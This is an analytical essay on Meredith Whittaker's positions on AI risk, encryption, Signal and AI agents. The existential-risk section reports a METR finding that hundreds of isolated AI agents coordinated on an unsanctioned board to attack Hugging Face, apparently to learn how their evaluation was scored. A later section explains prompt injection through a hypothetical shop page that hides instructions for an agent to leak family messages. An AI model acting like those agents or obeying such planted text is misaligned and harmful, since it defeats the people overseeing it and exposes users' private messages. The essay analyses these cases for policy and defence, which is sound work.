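In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker argues that academics' dependence on technology companies lets those companies influence what the public learns about AI. She compares this to the Cold War, when the US military shaped research and punished scientists who dissented.

AI Now itself had ties to large technology companies. According to WIRED, some of its early money came from Google, and Crawford worked for Microsoft. Google said it was also paying Whittaker's salary while she worked mostly for the institute. The institute has also had support from the MacArthur Foundation and from the Omidyar Network, whose money comes from the founder of eBay.

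Whittaker was still on Google's payroll when she criticised the company by name before Congress, which does not fit a simple theory that funders dictate conclusions. It fits better with the idea that a company tolerates a critic until she causes too much trouble, which would match her disputed account of why she left. But her critique must also apply to foundations, since they too choose which critics to pay. AI Now's readers should ask the same questions about its donors that she asks about everyone else's.

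### The dispute over existential risk

In April 2019, Whittaker was already telling people to worry about AI's present harms. Gotcha Mobi's *Artificial intelligence is already here. How will it change your life?* describes a podcast on which she and Crawford argued that listeners should think less about killer robots and more about what happens when software reads their résumés.

The disagreement became sharper in 2023. In March an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause training their most powerful models for six months. In May hundreds of scientists and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Whittaker signed neither, and in June she said she did not think the letter and the statement were in good faith, because the signatories included people who could pause AI themselves if they wanted to. This is a fair criticism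 of Sam Altman, who signed the May statement and continued to run OpenAI, but not of Yoshua Bengio or Stuart Russell, university scientists who signed both and did not run AI companies.

She also criticized Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google that spring to speak about the danger. In her Fast Company interview she compared him with Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's ethical AI team. Gebru lost her job in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of language models, although Google maintained that she had resigned. Whittaker complained that Hinton had not backed Gebru when it mattered, and that he now treated Gebru's concerns as less serious than his own. She argued that when a faulty system deprives someone of work or medical care, the harm to that person is already existential. Her criticism of Hinton's conduct may be right, but it has no bearing on whether his forecast is correct.

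By October 2026, Whittaker was arguing that warnings of AI turning on humanity have no scientific basis and that careless use is the more immediate danger, according to *Executiva que comanda o Signal contesta previsões de 'apocalipse de IA'* (Mohan, 2026), a BBC interview published in Portuguese. She cited a CNN report that a chatbot used by US intelligence had invented information about a Chinese ship supposedly carrying nuclear material, and that the United States had prepared a military response. She said a system that nearly causes a war in this way could not count as superintelligent.

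That may be true of the chatbot, but we can't infer from it what later systems will be able to do. She also agrees with her opponents more than she seems to think, because her example, an accidental war between nuclear powers, is one of the catastrophes they fear. She and her opponents disagree mainly about whether AI systems might also cause serious harm by acting against their operators' wishes.

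There is now some evidence that AI systems can act this way. In July 2026 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The independent evaluator METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored. This was far from an attempt to destroy humanity, and Whittaker could reasonably blame OpenAI's carelessness. But many AI systems did work together against a real company in ways nobody had authorised, so it is too strong to say that the fear has no scientific basis.

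Whittaker also cannot attribute all the warnings to self-interest. Fortune (2026) reported that a post by Jacob Coxon, the latest of several researchers to warn about AI, drew more than 100 million views within days. Jan Leike had resigned from OpenAI in 2024, writing that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team in February 2026. People who quit these jobs are unlikely to be advertising their employers' products. Leike's complaint is also close to Whittaker's own, that companies put growth before everything else.

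The two camps could even support some of the same laws. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Out of control* describes industry insiders who want enforceable treaties and a global licensing regime for superintelligence, which, unlike voluntary principles, would bind companies. Someone who shares Whittaker's concern about concentrated power might still object that the richest companies would get licences most easily. That is a reason to design the rules carefully, not to dismiss the danger. A government can regulate both facial recognition and dangerous AI agents.

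### Are chatbots just averages?

In a June 2026 interview with Bloomberg, Whittaker said chatbots "are not your friends" and "are not conscious beings", according to The Next Web's *Signal’s Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots ‘are not your friends’*. According to a Ukrainian report of the interview, she sometimes uses AI to format documents but does not ask it questions. She takes her thinking and writing seriously, and does not want to replace the work of developing an idea with a system that averages what already exists.

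This description of what AI can produce was out of date within months. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to certain optimisation problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) reported that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. Averaging the existing literature could not have produced it. Models learn statistical patterns from human work, as Whittaker says, but they can do more than repeat that work. The proof does not settle whether a chatbot is conscious, and it does not make a chatbot a friend.

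Her reason for doing her own thinking is stronger. In *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (September 2026), Terence Tao and other Fields Medal winners accepted that AI can now solve major problems but said the real goal is understanding. Someone who has AI develop an idea for them may get a correct answer without understanding it.

OpenAI's work in mathematics also supports her argument that AI concentrates power. Live Science (September 2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Very few universities could afford an experiment on that scale.

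## Signal, private communication and AI agents

Whittaker presents Signal as proof that a large communications service can operate without the surveillance business model. A company that makes its money from advertising has a reason to keep records of what its users write and whom they write to. Signal uses end-to-end encryption, so only the sender's and recipient's devices can decrypt a message. It also keeps as little other data as it can, so it has almost no user data to sell.

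Signal also lacks the financial pressure that Whittaker blamed for Google's decisions. It belongs to a non-profit foundation. Chalmers' *Signal and the fight for private communication* reports that Udbhav Tiwari, Signal's vice-president for strategy and global affairs, told a Swedish conference that it has no quarterly reports and no venture capitalists pushing for profit. The app's code is open, so outside experts can check whether it does what Signal promises.

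### What independence costs

Signal projected in November 2023 that it would need about $50 million a year by 2025. At the time, it was spending about $14 million a year on infrastructure, including $6 million on the text messages that confirm a new user's phone number. Soon after Whittaker took over, Fortune (2022) reported that she was leaning towards asking users for $3 or $5 each. Raising $50 million a year from $5 donations would take ten million donations annually. Protecting privacy also adds to Signal's costs. It was building its own payment system, which would not store names or card numbers, where an ordinary company would have used a standard one.

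Signal has relied on large donations, not just small gifts, to get this far. Brian Acton, a co-founder of WhatsApp, supplied the foundation's first $50 million in 2018. A rich donor cannot read anyone's messages but can stop giving, and Whittaker's own argument about academics who depend on technology companies also applies to Signal.

Signal also rents servers from the largest cloud companies. When Amazon's cloud service failed in October 2025, Signal went down too. Whittaker replied that a worldwide messaging service has no realistic alternative to Amazon and its few rivals. That is probably true, and she had told Congress that AI start-ups depend on large cloud companies in the same way. Signal therefore relies on Amazon's computers to deliver its users' messages, although Amazon cannot decrypt them.

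### Three ways to read a private message

Whittaker has used the word "backdoor" both for government access to encrypted messages and for AI agents. The risks are easier to judge separately.

| Method | Who reads the message | Where | Does the encryption still work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking or weakening encryption | An outsider, such as a hacker or a police force with a special key | Between the devices or on a server | No |
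| Client-side scanning | A program that checks content for a company or government | On the sender's device, before encryption | Yes, but the check comes first |
| An AI agent reading the screen | The operating system's assistant, or another company's agent | On any participant's device, after decryption | Yes |

Signal's encryption is strong. In November 2026, researchers announced a machine-checked proof of the security of its protocol, the rules the app uses to encrypt messages. According to Schneier on Security's *Entries Tagged "Signal"*, human experts reviewed the mathematical statement of each security goal. Agents running on a Gemini model then wrote more than six million lines of proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The proof does not cover what a phone does with a message after decrypting it.

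### The argument over scanning

In 2023 Whittaker campaigned against the UK's Online Safety Bill, which would let the authorities require companies to search encrypted messages for illegal material. "You cannot create a back door that only the good guys can go through," she told Fortune (2023), calling the idea "mathematically impossible".

Whittaker is right that a special key to everyone's messages is unsafe, because whoever steals it can use it. Client-side scanning does not need such a key, so the mathematical argument does not rule it out. The better objection is about who controls the scanning, since every phone would carry a program that compares its owner's messages with a list the owner cannot see. A government that can put abuse images on the list can later add political ones, and an attacker who takes over the program can see messages before they are encrypted.

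Supporters of scanning have a serious case. Companies find much child sexual abuse material by comparing pictures on their servers with digital fingerprints of known images. End-to-end encryption prevents this, so police lose the leads it produces. A scanner on the phone could make the same comparison and report only the matches, so no person would read ordinary messages. Each copy that a company misses does further harm to the person whose abuse it shows.

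This case is strongest for known images. A scanner can only estimate whether a new image shows abuse or an adult is grooming a child, and even a small error rate produces many false alarms on a large service. If a service carried a billion pictures a day and the scanner wrongly flagged one in 10,000, it would flag 100,000 innocent pictures every day.

Parliament passed the bill in September 2023, and it became law the next month. The Act lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, order a company to use approved technology to find child sexual abuse material in private messages. Shortly before the bill passed, ministers said Ofcom would use this power only where it was technically feasible, but they kept it in the law. Signal therefore won only a delay, because Ofcom could still issue an order if suitable technology became available.

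The European Commission proposed compulsory scanning in 2022, in a plan that critics call Chat Control. Signal described it as an existential threat and argued that "encryption either works for everyone, or it doesn't work for anyone." In November 2025 the member states agreed on a negotiating position without compulsory scanning. A separate, temporary exception to EU privacy law had allowed companies to scan voluntarily. The Next Web reported that the European Parliament voted in April 2026 to let the exception expire, and that Whittaker said again at the time that Signal would leave the EU rather than compromise its encryption. The vote did not decide what the permanent law will require.

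### Why a useful agent needs your messages

A phone must decrypt a message before its user can read it, and the operating system can then read it too. Private messengers have always relied on Apple, Google and Microsoft not to exploit this access. Whittaker argues that the companies are now abandoning that restraint because AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, can do little without access to the user's apps, files and accounts.

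Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, had predicted that people would let the company's Copilot assistant do all their Christmas shopping by following family group chats to learn who wants what. According to The Next Web, Whittaker said in her June 2026 interview with Bloomberg that Copilot would need access to her credit card, browser, Signal, home address and calendar, and the ability to message her siblings on her behalf.

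Suppose her sister mentions in the chat that her headphones have broken. Signal delivers the message encrypted and the phone decrypts it. Copilot captures the text from the screen, along with a brother's news about his divorce, because it cannot find hints about presents without reading everything else. If the phone cannot handle the task, Copilot sends the text to a server. It then opens the browser, chooses some headphones and pays.

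The shop's web page might contain hidden text telling any agent that reads it to copy recent messages into the order form. A language model receives both its user's request and the page as text, so it can follow text on the page as if it were an instruction. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Beatrice Nolan (2025), in *Signal's president warns AI agents are a threat to the internet's security*, lists stolen emails and hijacked accounts among the possible results. Whittaker thinks it is the most likely first way for attackers to reach encrypted messengers. If it worked here, a stranger would get the family's recent messages without breaking Signal's encryption, and the brother would not know that an agent was in the chat.

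Suleyman was describing a product that did not yet work reliably. "It can do it. It doesn't always get it right," he told Bloomberg (2025) about Copilot's shopping, which was still in testing. But parts of the example already exist. Apple's new Siri AI has a layer that coordinates a searchable index, the contents of the screen and tools that act inside apps, according to Scientific American's *Apple's new Siri can run your digital life. The catch is privacy*. *Signal blocks Apple, Google AI screenshotting* (Starks, 2026) notes reports from November 2026 that Meta's agent Muse had been able to read the text of Signal messages.

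Whittaker overstated the problem when she told Nolan that an agent's access to Signal "really nullifies our reason for being". Encryption still prevents a government or network operator from collecting everybody's messages in transit, which is a large part of the reason for using Signal. To exploit an agent, an attacker has to reach people who use one. The danger would be much greater if a company's servers kept captured messages from millions of phones, since one break-in could then expose them all.

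### From Recall to Siri

Signal first acted on this argument in response to Recall, a Windows feature that Microsoft announced in May 2024. Recall takes a screenshot every few seconds and stores the pictures in a searchable database. Microsoft withdrew it after security experts protested, then brought back a revised version a year later. *By Default, Signal Doesn't Recall* (jlund, 2025) explains that Signal's Windows 11 app marks its window with the flag that video services use to stop people copying films, so screenshots of the window come out blank.

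The flag does not distinguish between Recall and other software that needs to see the screen. jlund warned that screen readers and magnifiers for people with poor sight might stop working properly, so Signal let users turn the block off after a warning. Some users have to choose between reading their messages comfortably and blocking Recall. jlund blamed Microsoft for not giving developers more precise control.

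In December 2025 Whittaker and Tiwari presented the wider argument at the Chaos Communication Congress, an annual hacker conference in Germany. They were less concerned with how AI models behave than with the access that comes with them, according to hapticpaper's *Signal leaders warn agentic AI is an insecure, unreliable surveillance risk* (2026). An agent collects lasting permissions to accounts, messages and files, so malware or a prompt injection can do a great deal of damage from one place.

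They also called agents unreliable. Small error rates matter in long tasks. If errors were independent, an agent that gets each step right 95 per cent of the time would complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60 per cent of the time. An agent that notices and corrects its mistakes would do better, so this objection should weaken as agents improve. The objection about access would remain, because a more capable agent would probably get more permissions.

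On 20 November 2026 Signal extended its defence to phones. Whittaker (2026), in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy*, announced that the app would restrict the assistants in Apple's iOS 27 and Google's Android. The two versions work differently, as the anoni.net community's *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026) explains:

- On an iPhone with iOS 27, a setting named "Block Siri AI" prevents all screenshots of Signal, including the small preview that appears when the user switches apps. It is on by default.
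- On Android, Signal waits until it detects an assistant asking to read the screen. It then blocks all screenshots and shows a prompt that lets the user undo the change. A user who does so will not see the prompt again for 90 days.

Signal chose the weaker method on Android because it cannot reliably detect screenshot attempts on many manufacturers' versions of the system. With a permanent block, screenshots would fail and the app could not explain why. The Android method does not protect against an assistant that Signal fails to detect.

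The Mac app doesn't block screenshots because Signal found no dependable way to do so. Whittaker also acknowledges that an agent might get messages from files on the device. Phones can also keep the text of notifications in a local database. Techlore describes an attack that recovers Signal messages from that database, and suggests that people at high risk turn off message previews.

Whittaker also complains that other companies' agents, such as Muse, encourage users to grant them accessibility permissions. These permissions exist so that people with disabilities can operate their phones, so an operating system that withdrew them would hurt those users.

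Even a perfect block would protect only one phone. Signal warns on its help page that the setting does not stop other people from taking screenshots on their own devices. In a group of ten, the conversation is still exposed if nine people have the block switched on but the tenth reads it on a Mac with Siri AI.

Klosowski (2026) called the block "a useful new barrier" in *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*, a post for the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group. That seems fair, since the block closes the easiest route on many phones and Whittaker herself calls it incomplete.

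She asks Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to exclude an app from AI access, covering its screen, files and notifications, without disrupting its ordinary functions. She also asks for accurate documentation. Signal's engineers spent months forensically investigating Android and iOS to find out what the assistants do with an app's data. Engineers cannot design a defence against behaviour that the manufacturer has not described, so the companies would find it hard to justify refusing this second request except on grounds of secrecy.

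### Consent and usefulness

Companies that add AI to messaging reply that users choose to use it. According to Nolan, Meta told reporters that its AI features start only when somebody uses them, and that its assistant can read only the messages users send to it. This challenges Whittaker's premise that access takes privacy away from people, since they may be trading some of it for help they want.

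Whittaker answers that "no one wants AI in their messaging app" and dismisses the benefits as "yawn-inducing conveniences". Nolan found mixed demand, with some interest in translation and summaries. A person who cannot see the screen, or does not share a language with a relative, may get far more than convenience from an assistant. Signal partly concedes this by letting users switch the block off.

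Her stronger answer is that the other people in the conversation, such as the sister with the broken headphones, did not agree to let Copilot read their messages. The recipient could always have shown those messages to somebody, but would have chosen which ones. An agent can pass on a whole conversation without either person noticing.

### Keeping the data on the device

If the agent runs entirely on the phone, no server receives the messages. heise online's *New chatbot Siri* reported before the release of iOS 27 that Apple answers as many requests as possible on the device. Portnoy and Klosowski (2026), in *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, consider this less concerning but note that some tasks need more computing power than a phone has.

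Local processing removes only one step of Whittaker's argument. jlund notes that a model on a user's own computer could still scan documents to build an advertising profile. A malicious web page can also cause a local agent with a browser to send messages out. To prevent that, a developer would have to limit what the agent may do after it has read private text, for example by requiring the user to approve anything it sends.

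### Encrypted AI services

Moxie Marlinspike, who created Signal, has proposed a way to keep text private from a server's owner even when a task needs a server. His AI assistant, Confer, encrypts a user's prompts so that the company running the service cannot read them.

*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes how private inference generally works. The prompt travels encrypted to a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer whose contents the operator should not be able to see. The hardware signs a certificate identifying the code that runs inside. Before sending anything, the user's app can compare that certificate with published fingerprints of the code and stop if they don't match. Apple has its own system for keeping server requests private, called Private Cloud Compute. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing private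 processing.

The method depends on the hardware and on everything around it. The security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to many providers, then disconnected three providers. One was apparently Phala, which offers only TEE-based processing. Miller cautions that this is a small sample, and it does not show that anyone broke the protected hardware, but it is reason enough for buyers not to treat the TEE label as a guarantee.

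Whittaker objects that such systems leave the provider to decide how much privacy users get. Her objection is weaker against a service whose code and certificates outsiders can check, because they could see a change, and stronger against an operating-system company, which controls both the server and the phone software that decides what to send. Florian Schaub, a privacy researcher at the University of Michigan, told Scientific American that Apple's openness to inspection helps experts and regulators test its claims, although most consumers cannot inspect code themselves.

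Confer also solves a narrower problem than the one in the shopping example. Its users choose what to reveal when they type a question, but an agent that can read a family chat and use a credit card is still vulnerable to prompt injection, however well its server protects the text.

### What the operating-system companies have offered

Apple has gone furthest, adding a setting called "Excluded Apps" that lets users stop Siri from reading chosen apps. It came with iOS 27.2, whose release notes appeared on 26 October 2026. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed it as a change EFF had campaigned for. The Mac has the same setting, which Signal recommends there in place of the missing block. But each user has to find it, and Whittaker wants developers to be able to make the choice for the whole app.

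For now, fewer people are exposed than her warnings might suggest. According to *The Excluded Apps setting for Siri AI in iOS 27.2* (2026), Siri AI needs a recent iPhone and works in six languages, and Apple does not offer it on iPhones or iPads in the EU or mainland China. Google's automatic screen reading worked only in English at the end of November. Users could turn it off, but only for all apps at once.

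Smalley (2026) reported in *Signal blocks screenshots by Apple, Google operating systems* that Google and Microsoft declined to comment on Signal's announcement and that Apple did not immediately respond. Whittaker wrote that she was "cautiously optimistic" because Google and Apple were discussing the problem with Signal. Microsoft's Recall already excludes a web browser's private windows by default, and jlund asked for private messengers to get at least the same treatment.
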